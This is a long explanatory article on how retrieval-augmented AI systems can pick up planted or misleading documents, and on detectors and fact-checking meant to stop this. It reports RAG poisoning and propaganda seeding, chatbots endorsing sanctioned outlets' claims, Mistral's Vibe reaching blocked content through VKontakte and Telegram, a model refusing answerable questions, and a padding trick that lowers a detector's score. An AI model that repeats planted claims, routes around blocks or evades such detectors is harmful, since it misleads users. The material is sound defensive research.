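# Detecting misleading or biased source documents before a language model uses them

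## How retrieved documents shape a model's answer

Many AI systems search for documents before answering a question and use what they find to write the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ChatGPT and Gemini do this when they search the web, as do assistants that companies set up to search their own files. RAG lets a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) answer questions about events after its training, and it gives readers sources to check. But it also means that content from false, slanted or planted documents can end up in the answer. Detection before generation aims to prevent this by using software to score the documents before the model writes.

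### From a question to an answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "Does a humidifier help a child's cough?"

Long before a user asks a question, the system splits each document in its retrieval corpus, the collection it will search, into passages of about a paragraph, since whole documents are long and mostly irrelevant to the question. A small model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. This model has been trained to give similar numbers to texts about similar things.

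When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Many systems add a score for shared keywords. The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few, say five. The software then puts those passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them, and the generator (the language model) writes a reply. On the open web, a search engine does most of the retrieval, but the steps are the same.

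The similarity formula compares only the vectors of two texts, so it doesn't measure whether a passage is true. "Humidifiers relieve a child's cough" and "Humidifiers do not relieve a child's cough" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they tend to get similar vectors. If a manufacturer's page used a parent's exact question as its heading, and a hospital page discussed humidifiers only in one paragraph on croup, the manufacturer's page would score higher on similarity, even if every sentence on it were false.

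Web search engines weigh signs of authority, such as links from other sites, so a high rank is some evidence of quality. But publishers can fake those signs. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) lists this as a technique of "RAG poisoning", his term for manipulating what models retrieve from the open internet.

Relevant search results can repeat false claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and put false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to four search engines. NPR judged separately whether each first-page link was relevant and whether it repeated the falsehood uncritically. A search failed when all the relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines failed this way more often than chatbots failed to challenge the same stories.

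The generator can also make claims that its passages don't support. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews had no support in the cited sources. Cleaning up the passages therefore removes only one cause of wrong answers.

### Where a detector can stand

A detector is any classifier or rule that scores a passage, document or source as misleading. It can run when a document enters the corpus, after retrieval, or just before generation.

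When a document enters the index, the detector can use its full text, date, author, web address and links. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so a check may take minutes, and its result can be reused for every later question. But at one second per passage, checking a million passages takes about eleven and a half days of computing, most of it spent on passages that no question will ever retrieve. The detector also can't yet judge whether a document is reliable for a particular question. A humidifier manufacturer's page, for example, may be sound on cleaning the humidifier but poor on treating a cough. Finally, a company can check its own files at entry, but it can't control what enters the index if its chatbot relies on someone else's search engine.

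After retrieval, the detector has the question and a shortlist of perhaps fifty passages. It can score each passage as an answer to that question, and if it drops one, the next in rank moves up. But the person who asked is now waiting, so the detector has only a fraction of a second, which favours a small classifier over a large language model.

Just before generation, only the final five passages are left. With so few texts, a system can run a slow check, even one in which a second language model compares all five with one another, though this adds a few seconds' delay. At this stage the system can also use milder measures than deletion, such as a note telling the generator who owns a source. However, replacements are harder to find. If four of the five passages fail the check, the system has to search again or answer from the one that remains.

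### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which a passage counts as flagged. (A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance that the passage is misleading. That holds only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted them.)

In an invented example, 20 of 100 passages are misleading. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags 18 passages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 15/18, or 83%. Its recall, the share of misleading passages that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of sound passages that it flags, is 3/80, or about 4%. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector might flag 30 passages, 18 of them correctly. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 60% and the false positive rate would rise to 15%.

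No single threshold for flagging passages is right in every case. A misleading passage that the detector misses may end up in the answer, while a false alarm removes a sound source, possibly the only one that disagreed with the rest. Precision also depends on how common misleading passages are, so a test set in which half the passages are misleading will overstate the detector's precision in settings where they are rarer.

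Many detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports a second text, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Suppose the second text is "Humidifiers relieve a child's cough." A trial report that children coughed just as much with a humidifier as without one would contradict it. A report that humidifier sales rise every winter would be neutral, although it shares words with the claim. NLI can therefore distinguish passages that support a claim from those that contradict it, which similarity alone can't do. It doesn't settle which of two contradictory texts is true, so a detector needs some further reason to trust one of them.

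### How much gets through

The largest recent test comes from Demos, a British cross-party think tank. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine studied how models handle material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. But Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and gave the prompts to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The narratives were lurid, and included a claim that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products.

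Miller puts the total at 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, about 500, the model served the operation's purpose, either by endorsing the story or by treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without any sign that the source was under sanctions. Nilsson-Julien reports that 52% rejected or debunked the false claims in some way.

The two bad categories measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together to conclude that nearly half the answers failed. An answer in the 30.9% left its reader uninformed about a source, which is a real fault, but a smaller one than telling the reader that the meat story is true.

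The choice of models also matters. Miller calls the five models "frontier", which is too strong a label for a set that includes GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model in the study, and that only developers, not ChatGPT users, could access it. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its finished product. These replies are self-interested, but they limit how far the 16.6% figure applies to the chatbots most people use.

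flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemic against the Demos report, makes a harsher objection. It complains that the prompts were leading and that the researchers never checked whether the models had found the stories online or remembered them from training. The second complaint matters for detection because filtering retrieved passages cannot remove what a model remembers from training. Miller counted 437 unique links to the operation's content, which suggests retrieval, at least for the answers that included links. Running the same prompts with web search switched off would separate the two explanations. The blogger also suspects the test design because NewsGuard once got exactly the same figure, 16.6%, in a test on Australian election falsehoods, but one matching figure is weak evidence for that.

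In September 2026, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) published a test of whether chatbots would provide content from Russian state outlets that the EU has banned. ABC Color's *ChatGPT, Gemini y otros chatbots permiten acceder a medios rusos sancionados* (2026) lists seven assistants and six outlets, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti, while Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) counts six assistants. RSF ran the tests in June and August, according to The Insider. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied most readily and produced full press reviews with headlines, links and excerpts. Gemini at first declined to give links but later provided them, and only Meta AI refused every time.

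RSF asked for the content outright, so its test included no false claims to reject and gives no rejection rate to compare with Demos's 52%. A user who asks for RT's headlines and gets them has not been misled about where they came from. The most useful case for designing detectors is Vibe, Mistral's assistant, because it found banned outlets' content in places that a block on listed web addresses would have missed. ABC Color reports that when Vibe could not open some of the banned sites, it found Sputnik's material on the Russian social network VKontakte and an application that pulled RT's content from Telegram.

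In an earlier test, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about NATO, peace talks and other topics connected with the war in Ukraine. Across 300 prompts in five languages, nearly one answer in five referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. That figure, too, needs careful interpretation, because an answer may cite a state outlet to rebut it.

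The results look better for finished products answering ordinary questions. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard asked the six most widely used chatbots in the US, all with web access, 30 questions about 15 false narratives. Each narrative had a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with a correct reply or challenged the premise, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers passed. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google disputed the method, saying that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. The grading was strict. NPR did not count it as a success when Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian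 soldiers staying illegally in France, then added in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

### The Pravda network and the question of intent

Concern about planted documents took hold in March 2025, when NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard took this as a sign of "LLM grooming", which means deliberately publishing falsehoods online so that language models will pick them up in training or through search.

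Four researchers at Manchester and Bern then ran their own preliminary audit and got far lower numbers. According to flyingpenguin, chatbots repeated the false claims in 5% of answers and cited the suspect sites in 8%, usually with a warning. The researchers also objected that NewsGuard had not released its prompts and had counted cautious answers as failures. Grading therefore explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%, but nobody can work out how much without the prompts. Unlike the higher figure, the lower one comes with an explanation. The suspect citations appeared almost entirely when a prompt matched a story that only the network had covered. The researchers attributed this to data voids, topics on which few or no reliable sources have written. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, describes the same weakness. Morgan Wack,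 who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents whose stated goal includes shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war and its leaders. This is decent evidence that someone intends to influence the models, but not that they have succeeded. Demos also offered technical evidence. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages from the Prigozhin operation allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds the instruction that allows this, max-snippet:-1, to pages by default, and that Demos's own release page has it. The reply holds up, since the Euronews article on the RSF test has the same instruction in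 its code. A detector that treated the instruction as a sign of planted content would flag a good part of the ordinary news.

The two explanations call for different defences. If operators plant documents to influence models, the documents may contain signs of this that a detector can look for. If the trouble comes from data voids, the bad passage may look ordinary and rank first only because nobody else has written on the subject. Removing it then leaves the generator with no source, so the system needs a way to notify the user that no reliable source was found. Otherwise the generator will fall back on what it learned in training.

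## What makes a document misleading

Building a detector starts with deciding which documents it should flag. Researchers use at least three definitions of a misleading document, and the same page often meets one definition but not another.

Under the falsehood definition, a document is misleading if it states something false. A humidifier manufacturer's page would be misleading if it claimed the product cures croup. A checker can apply this definition with only the statement and evidence against it.

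Under the reader definition, a document is misleading if it would lead a reasonable reader to a false conclusion, even if every sentence in it is true. The same manufacturer could truthfully report that nine in ten parents saw their child's cough clear up within three weeks of buying a humidifier. The page would still mislead readers if it left out that most coughs clear up in that time anyway. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness in nearly the same way, as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants.

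Under the model definition, a document misleads a language model on a question if the model answers correctly without any document but wrongly when given that one. The same document can therefore mislead one model and not another, and it can stop misleading a chatbot that switches to a better model.

None of these definitions depends on the author's intent, because an honest mistake can put the same false claim into a model's answer as a deliberate lie.

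### Five hard cases

The definitions come apart on documents such as these:

| Document | Does it state something false? | Would it lead a reasonable reader to a false conclusion? | Would it make a model answer wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statistic without its denominator | No | Often | On some questions |
| Honest typing error | Yes | Yes, unless the error is obvious | Often, if the model relies on the passage |
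| Satire | Yes | No, if the reader can tell that it is satire | Possibly, if the passage lacks the signs of satire |
| Page that was right two years ago | Only as a statement about today | If it has no date | On questions about today |
| Opinion post | Often nothing anyone can check | Rarely | If the model takes the opinion for evidence |

Yi's data include an example of a missing denominator. In August 2023 Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, posted that US credit card debt was above $1 trillion for the first time. The number was right, and Justice used it to criticise Joe Biden's economic policies. But total debt tends to set records whenever prices and the population grow, so a reader who wants to know whether families are worse off needs the debt as a share of their income. A detector that checked only whether Justice's sentence was true would pass it. A model could use the post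 to answer "Did credit card debt pass $1 trillion in 2023?" correctly, but the same post could mislead it on "Are American families deeper in debt than ever?"

A clinic's leaflet might give a child's dose of medicine as 50 ml when the author meant 5 ml. A parent might notice that 50 ml is ten teaspoons and ring the clinic, but a model might just repeat the number. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measured how often a small model repeated altered facts from its retrieved passages. The model did so in 35.7% of runs with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The experimenters altered the facts on purpose, but the model received only the text, so an honest error of the same size should have the same effect. The prompt probably made things worse. It told the model to answer only from the retrieved text, and the model declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, even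 though it clearly could have answered some of the questions without them.

Moderate errors can do more harm than subtle or obvious ones. *RAGStress* (2026) inserted contradictions of three strengths into retrieved text. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Three other models also scored lowest with moderate contradictions, though for some of them the difference was within the margin of error. Perhaps models give less weight to a number that is obviously absurd.

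Nearly every sentence in a satirical news article is false, but a reasonable reader can tell from the site's name and the tone that it is a joke. A model may have fewer of these clues, because it can receive a passage from the middle of the article without the headline or the site's name. Whether the article misleads the model then depends partly on where the software split the text.

A page that gave the correct passport fee two years ago was true when its author wrote it. It is false only if one reads "the fee is £80" as a statement about today. A visible date would warn a reasonable reader, and it might help a model too, if the date reaches the prompt. But the page is still the right source for a question about the old fee, so no single label fits it. (Outdated pages are also one reason why retrieved sources disagree.)

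An opinion post can mislead a model even when it contains little that a fact-checker could test. Most readers would take "Washington has abandoned the steel towns" as somebody's view, but a model that has to judge a related claim true or false may treat it as evidence.

### True statements that mislead

Fabrication accounts for a minority of the messages that fact-checkers examine. Yi collected 2,216 such messages from 2019 to 2025 and classified 2,052 of them by their main misleading mechanism. This was unsupported inference in 24.8%, exaggeration in 22.8%, omission or selective presentation in 17.6%, and fabrication or alteration in about 16%. One message accurately reported changes in the Supplemental Poverty Measure, a US statistic, but encouraged readers to credit Donald Trump with a fall in poverty and blame Biden for a rise, without adequately accounting for the pandemic and temporary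 relief programmes.

These shares describe disputed political speech, because fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful, and 44% of Yi's messages came from politicians or candidates. A company's own files would probably contain more outdated pages and less exaggeration.

The difference between the falsehood and reader definitions also makes it hard to grade a detector. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 mini score how misleading claims were, then compared the scores with fact-checkers' verdicts. False claims averaged 0.918 and true ones 0.656. At a threshold of 0.86, the model caught 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims, but it also flagged 47.8% of the true or mostly true ones. Under the falsehood definition, those are all false positives. But fact-checkers had found the true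 claims worth checking, and some of them may well be misleading under the reader definition. True-or-false verdicts aren't enough to tell how many of the true claims were flagged in error.

To label a document by the reader definition, someone must establish what a reader would conclude from fuller information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) offers a workable test for news previews, which consist of a headline and an image. A preview is misleading if the full article would significantly correct, restrict or overturn the reader's first impression, but not if the article only adds detail.

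This test works because the missing information is in a known place. When a document leaves out the crucial fact entirely, a detector has to look outside the document. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares several articles about the same event and looks for important statements that one of them omits. The method needs a threshold for how similar two sentences must be to count as the same statement. If the threshold is badly chosen, the software can miss a reworded statement and wrongly report that the article omitted it.

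Even a real omission is weak evidence that an article is misleading, since every article leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight types of omission in news. One is the exclusion of comparative data, such as a denominator. Another, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. A detector therefore has to judge whether the missing fact would have changed the reader's conclusion.

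### RAGUARD

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGUARD, the clearest use of the model definition, in *Worse than Zero-shot?*. (It is unrelated to RAGuard, a filter for planted text.) They took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact that they reduced to true or false. Their documents are 16,331 Reddit posts, each linked to one of the claims. People wrote these posts to one another, whereas most other tests of this kind use text that researchers have doctored.

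Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each post together with its claim and asked whether, based on the post, the model agreed with the claim. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched the fact-check and misleading if it didn't. Posts with no bearing on the claim were labelled irrelevant. A post that debunks a false claim counts as supporting, because it supports the correct verdict. The misleading posts number 1,812, about 11% of the total, and belong to 788 of the claims.

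Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 judged 74.5% of claims correctly without documents, but only 36.0% when it received misleading posts. GPT-4o fell from 67.3% to 46.0%. With the misleading posts, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing true or false at random.

Those scores come from older models, and tests of newer models use other material. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a different work from *RAGStress*, tested whether GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would adopt a planted wrong answer to a trivia question. Such a question is very different from a Reddit argument about a politician's record, so the test can't show how a current model would score on RAGUARD.

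The fall from 74.5% to 36.0% is also hard to interpret because it compares different sets of claims. Zeng and colleagues don't give a separate score for answering without documents on the 788 claims that have a misleading post. If those claims were already harder, the posts caused only part of the fall.

A document misleads a model only if the model would have answered correctly without it, and the labelling doesn't check this either. GPT-4 may have been wrong about some claims before it read the post, which then only failed to correct it. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly on its own. On these questions, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 still became steadily less accurate as the share of misleading passages rose. *CUE-R* (2026) changes one piece of evidence at a time, for example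 by replacing or duplicating it, so a wrong answer can be traced to a single passage.

The wording of the labelling prompt matters even more. GPT-4 had to say whether it agreed with the claim "based on the document". If a post argues against a true claim and GPT-4 reads it correctly, the post gets the misleading label, even though GPT-4 may have believed none of it. In practice, the label records whether the post's stance, as GPT-4 read it, matches the fact-check.

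Accurate posts could therefore be labeled misleading. The test set's public card, *RAGuard*, from UCSC-IRKM at the University of California, Santa Cruz, shows the labels for the first hundred claims in alphabetical order. It marks as true the claim that General Motors was the world's largest carmaker again after its bailout, and it labels three posts about that claim misleading. A post from a later year that correctly named Toyota as the largest could have received that label. The card also marks as true both "22 veterans take their own lives each day" and a separate claim that 20 do, so an accurate post about either figure could count as misleading evidence about the other.

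### Would other models fail on the same posts?

The main objection to RAGUARD is that the test is circular. Zeng and colleagues picked out the misleading posts because GPT-4 failed on them, so similar models were likely to fail on them too. Suppose that models A and B each misjudge 10 of 100 posts, and that 6 of the posts are the same. A researcher who tested B only on A's ten failures would report an accuracy of 40%, although B judges 90% of all the posts correctly. In general:

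P(B wrong | A wrong) = P(B wrong) + Cov(A wrong, B wrong) / P(A wrong)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same posts. The more similar the models' mistakes are, the worse B looks on posts chosen using A.

Zeng and colleagues defend the labels partly by showing that they aren't peculiar to GPT-4. They compared labels from different models and reported kappas of 0.79 and 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

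κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both values look reasonably good, since a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But this agreement doesn't answer the objection, because models that share the same weaknesses would also agree on the labels.

The kappas may also hide disagreement about which posts are misleading. Among the posts for the card's first hundred claims, 71% are irrelevant, 15% supporting and 14% misleading. If two models agreed perfectly on which posts are irrelevant and chose randomly between the other two labels in those proportions, their observed agreement would be about 0.86 and their chance agreement 0.55, giving a kappa of 0.68. So if the published kappas cover all three labels, the lower one could occur even if the models agreed only by chance on which relevant posts are misleading. A kappa for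 the relevant posts alone would show whether they agree more than that.

The human study is better evidence. Four people judged 64 items, of which 20 had misleading posts, 36 had supporting posts and 8 had unrelated ones. They consistently did better than the models, which suggests that the models made mistakes that were avoidable given the posts. But the study was small. On the 20 items with misleading posts, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The participants may also have remembered how some of the more famous campaign claims turned out.

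If the result holds, it widens the gap between the definitions. Posts that people can handle aren't very misleading by the reader definition, even if a model handles them badly. Zeng and colleagues' published examples include an opinion that a model read as fact, a wrong year, and a confusion of million with billion, all of which an attentive person could catch.

The scores also offer some evidence that the labels captured more than GPT-4's quirks. The score for Claude 3.5, which comes from a different company, fell by 38.5 points, while the score for GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, fell by 21.3. If the labels captured only GPT-4's quirks, GPT-4o's score should have fallen the most.

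Other researchers have avoided the circularity by deciding in advance how to corrupt the documents. *MIRAGE* (2026), for instance, uses four kinds of corruption. In *RAGStress*, changing the meaning of the retrieved text lowered accuracy by between 10 and 71 percentage points, and several systems did worse than they had with no documents. Off-topic text lowered accuracy by 5 points at most. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) gave a model a common misconception as its only context for each of 500 questions, and a standard RAG system answered 15.0% correctly. The test was a deliberate worst case and counted refusals and hedged answers as failures.

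Good documents have the opposite effect, even on political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on PolitiFact claims and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the possible verdicts. Without documents, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. With a curated collection to search, the best of them, GPT-4o, reached 0.90. These scores aren't comparable with RAGUARD's accuracies, but they do show that good documents help. Misleading documents can make a model perform worse than it does with no documents, and that finding doesn't depend on RAGUARD's labels, although the size of the drop that Zeng and colleagues measured does.

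### What a detector learns from each kind of label

A detector trained on true-or-false verdicts can learn to compare statements with evidence, if it is given evidence. If it is given only the text, it can at best learn what false claims tend to look like. Such a detector would probably miss the clinic's misprint, since "50 ml" looks as normal as "5 ml". Even with perfect evidence, a detector trained this way would accept Justice's trillion dollars and flag satire that fools nobody.

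Labels based on what a reader would conclude are closer to what most operators want, but the available examples are mostly misleading. Only 63 of Yi's messages are labelled as not misleading, while 2,052 are labelled with a misleading mechanism. A detector that flagged every message would have 97% precision and 100% recall without being able to tell misleading messages from sound ones. A useful training set would need many more sound documents on the same subjects.

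Current models already have trouble with sound messages. Yi gave five models each claim with a little context, but without the fact-check. They were good at describing what a reader would take from the message, and between 84% and 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference. On recognising messages that were not misleading, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models had F1 scores between 0.031 and 0.184, and Claude Fable 5 managed 0.393. The tiny number of sound messages accounts for some of this, as Yi acknowledges. But the models also lacked the evidence that would have shown whether the reader's conclusion was justified. (GPT-5.6 Sol had an advantage, if anything, because Yi had used it to extract the evidence behind the labels, which people then checked.)

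A more troublesome problem is that a detector trained on RAGUARD's labels would learn to remove posts that debunk false claims. Among the first hundred claims on the card, 81 of the 85 misleading labels are on posts about true claims, although a third of the claims are false. A detector that knew the verdicts could flag every relevant post about a true claim. It would catch 95% of the misleading posts, and 66% of its flags would be correct. But a system that has to search for evidence doesn't know the verdict, so the pattern left for the detector to learn is that misleading posts dispute the claim. If it used that pattern on false claims, it would remove the posts that debunk them, which make up 54 of the 58 relevant posts about false claims in the first hundred.

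## Checking a document's claims against outside evidence

A detector can check a document for false statements by comparing each claim with evidence from elsewhere. Researchers developed this method, called automated fact-checking, mainly to help journalists. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) proposes using it on the documents that AI systems retrieve. He argues that true and false statements often look alike, so a system has to search for outside evidence, as a careful reader would.

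*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) lists the usual fact-checking steps: find the claims worth checking, see whether anyone has already checked them, gather evidence, reach a verdict on each claim and explain it. To check a whole document, the software must also split the text into claims beforehand and combine the verdicts afterwards.

### One passage, step by step

Suppose a parent asks whether a humidifier will cure croup, a childhood illness with a barking cough. The retriever returns this invented passage from a manufacturer's page:

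"A virus usually causes croup. Moist air cures it within an hour. Nine in ten paediatricians recommend the MistAir 200, because every family deserves a quiet night."

A language model first rewrites the text as single claims that each make sense alone. The model replaces "it" with "croup", because a search for "moist air cures it" would find little. It also separates the claim about paediatricians from the sentiment about families. Mistakes at this step affect the final result. If the model shortened "may ease mild cases" to "cures croup", the detector would refute something the author never wrote.

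A filter then removes any statement that nobody could check, which in this case is the sentiment about families. That leaves three claims: that a virus usually causes croup, that moist air cures it within an hour, and that nine in ten paediatricians recommend the product. If the system has time to check only one, it should check the claim about moist air, because a parent who believes it might delay seeing a doctor. The system can also look up each claim in a database of earlier fact-checks. Schlichtkrull expects this to work well because misleading claims often recur.

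For claims that nobody has checked before, the system searches a checking collection, a set of documents that the operator trusts as evidence. For health questions, this might hold clinical guidelines and reviews of trials. The wording of the search strongly affects what it finds. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of searching the web for evidence on the same 20 claims in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, questions written by a language model found it for 9, and questions written by people found it for 16. For the claim about moist air, a good question would be "How long does croup usually last?" An answer of several days would count against a cure within an hour, even if the document it came from never mentions humidifiers.

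Next, an NLI model or a larger language model compares the evidence with each claim. For example, it labels the claim about the cause of croup "supported" if a guideline attributes most croup to viruses, and the claim about moist air "refuted" if a review of trials found that moist air made no difference. It labels the claim about paediatricians and the MistAir 200 "not enough evidence" if the collection contains nothing about them.

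Some evidence may support a claim while other evidence contradicts it, so the system needs a rule for reaching a verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use a simple rule in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* The verdict is "refuted" if at least one finding contradicts the claim and none supports it, and "supported" if at least one finding supports it and none contradicts it. If there are findings on both sides and nothing resolves the conflict, the verdict is "conflicting". If there are no usable findings, the system abstains.

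Both kinds of model sometimes reach verdicts without any real evidence. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used NLI model, bart-large-mnli, gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to unrelated texts, so it could treat an article on air conditioning as refuting the claim about paediatricians. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from their test and left only passages about other claims, their systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The evidence didn't justify those verdicts, though some may have been right because a model can remember facts from training.

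### From three verdicts to one score

The detector now has to turn its verdicts into a score for the passage. Suppose the model's probabilities that each claim is refuted are 0.02 for the virus, 0.90 for the cure and 0.10 for the paediatricians. Its probabilities that each is supported are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the result depends on the combining rule:

| Combining rule | Score | Flagged? |
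|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of refutation | 0.90 | Yes |
| Average probability of refutation | 0.34 | No |
| Average probability that a claim lacks support | 0.64 | Yes |
| Average refutation, weighted for "What causes croup?" | 0.07 | No |
| Average refutation, weighted for "Will a humidifier cure croup?" | 0.65 | Yes |

(The weights for the virus, the cure and the paediatricians are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the question about causes, and 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 for the question about humidifiers.)

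Taking the highest probability prevents harmless claims from offsetting a dangerous one, but it penalises long documents. If a checker wrongly refutes 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a document with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false refutation (1 − 0.95²⁰). Averaging avoids this but is easy to exploit. A manufacturer who added seven true sentences about croup would lower the average from 0.34 to 0.12 without changing the false one. Counting unsupported claims is even harsher than taking the highest probability, because it penalises a document whenever the collection has nothing on the subject.

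Weighting claims by whether they matter to the question suits retrieval best, but a model has to judge which ones do, and that adds another source of error. A system can also delete the refuted sentences and pass on the rest instead of scoring the whole document.

Fact-checking is slow, which limits where a detector can use it. Systems in the contest that Akhtar and colleagues ran took 7 to 54 seconds per claim on a single graphics processor. At those speeds, checking five passages with three claims each would take about two to thirteen minutes if the claims were checked one at a time. Where the operator controls the corpus, it therefore makes sense to check claims when documents are added and leave only the weighting until a question arrives.

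### How often the verdicts are right

FEVER, a test set from 2018, established the pattern of finding evidence and then deciding whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. But it used claims written for the test and evidence only from Wikipedia. SciFact (2020) paired claims written by experts with scientific abstracts. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) then collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the web. It added a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and excluded evidence published after the claim. Its annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.619, so people often differed even when they had the evidence. AVeriTeC remains a standard test, and *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) uses it as its main one.

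The official AVeriTeC score counts a claim only if the system gets the verdict right and also finds good enough evidence. The winner of the first contest scored 63%, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The 2025 winner, CTU AIC, scored 33.17%. This doesn't mean that fact-checking got worse. The organisers had brought in new claims, restricted entrants to open models on one graphics processor, and changed how they measured evidence. The new measure splits the reference evidence into single facts and calculates

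recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports / all reference facts

A system gets credit for a claim only if its recall of the facts in the reference evidence exceeds 0.5, so finding two of four facts earns no credit, even with the right verdict. This is strict, because different evidence can justify the same verdict. People rated 79% of a sample of the retrieved evidence as mostly or very relevant to the claim, although 41% of the sample covered little or none of the reference evidence.

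Accuracy on the verdict alone gives higher figures, but they partly reflect how many of the test claims are false. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. GPT-4o scored 53.2% with no evidence, while InFact, which gives the same model a collection to search, scored 72.4%. HerO scored 75.2%, and the paper's own system, also called ClaimCheck, scored highest at 76.4%. But 61% of the claims are false according to the reference verdicts, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%, only about 15 points below the best system.

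Results also depend heavily on the subject. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested SANCTUARY, a system from the 2025 contest, on several datasets. It judged about 70% of claims correctly on both AVeriTeC and SciFact. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts, it scored 37%, barely more than the 35% from random guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of each claim scored 60%.

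On ClimateCheck, Llama 3.1 70B was 19 points less accurate with retrieved abstracts than with the claim alone, and a frontier model also did worse with retrieved evidence. The abstracts were genuine research, so evidence can mislead a checker without being false. It may just be about something slightly different. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators, the two Llama models gained between 14 and 22 points across the four sets. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

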